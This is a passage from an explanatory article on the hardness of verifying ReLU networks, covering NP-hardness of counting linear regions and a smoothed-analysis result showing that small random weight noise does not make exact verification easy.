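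There is also no efficient general method for finding that number in advance. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, with two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's function has more than one linear piece. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions within an exponential factor. In practice, one has to start listing regions and stop if there are too many. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster counting methods for networks trained by gradient descent, since these seem to have fewer regions.

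### Random noise does not remove the hardness

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that a little random noise does not in general make hard networks easy to verify, as it might if their hardness depended on exact coincidences between their weights. The paper uses smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses an instance, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and one measures the average running time over the noise. Smoothed analysis had previously explained why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

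In his model, each weight and bias independently receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The result is rounded to a multiple of 2^(−B), where B is the largest number of bits used for any number in the original instance, and then limited to the range from −2 to 2. The allowed inputs and the limit on the output do not change.

The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. If so, no verifier that always answers correctly has an average running time polynomial in the network's size, B and 1/σ for every original network. This holds even for σ = 2^(−11) (about 0.0005) and for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each have at most three inputs.

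The proof is another reduction from 3-SAT, with four neurons per clause. If the three parts of a clause have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the clause adds

(2/3) · [ReLU(q₁ − 1/2) + ReLU(q₂ − 1/2) + ReLU(q₃ − 1/2)] − ReLU((q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − 1/3)

to the output. This is 1/3 if one, two or three parts are true, and 0 if none is. Fractional inputs give no advantage. If all three values are 1/2, for example, the clause contributes −1/6. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 rounded up, never lowers the total. For a formula with c clauses, the largest output is therefore (c − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

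An ordinary NP-hardness proof would distinguish only u = 0 from u ≥ 1, a difference of 1/3 in the largest output. The network has up to about 14c weights and biases, so the combined effect of the noise could exceed this difference once c is large. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem of Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The largest output is then either c/3 or at most 3c/10. The limit is set halfway between these values, at 19c/60, which leaves a margin of c/60 on each side.

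The margin now grows at the same rate as the effect of the noise. At σ = 2^(−11), his upper bound on the change in output averages about 0.009c, while the margin is about 0.017c. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−c/8), which is below 0.04% for his formulas because they have at least 64 clauses. A verifier that was fast on average could therefore decide these formulas. Adding the noise, running the verifier, and stopping it if it took a hundred times longer than its average would give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

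The noise level in the theorem is small compared with weights of up to 1, but simulations suggest that the construction can tolerate more noise. Soltanalian built networks from independent blocks, each encoding eight clauses, and added noise with σ = 0.042. The correct answer stayed the same in 69.5% of cases with one block and in 99.1% with 128 blocks. At σ = 0.063, this share no longer approached 100%.

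The work is a technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models to develop the proof and draft the text. Wurm cites the result alongside his own theorem about unknown weights. In Wurm's problem, an adversary chooses the weights within given ranges, whereas Soltanalian adds noise once and then considers an ordinary verification problem.

The theorem is compatible with fast verification of trained networks. It concerns networks that an adversary chooses before noise is added to the weights, and in which the number of inputs and the number of unstable neurons both grow with the size of the formula. Soltanalian notes that polynomial-time algorithms remain possible when the number of inputs is fixed, when few neurons are unstable, or when training leaves a wide margin. His result shows that slightly random weights are not enough by themselves to make every network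 easy to verify.
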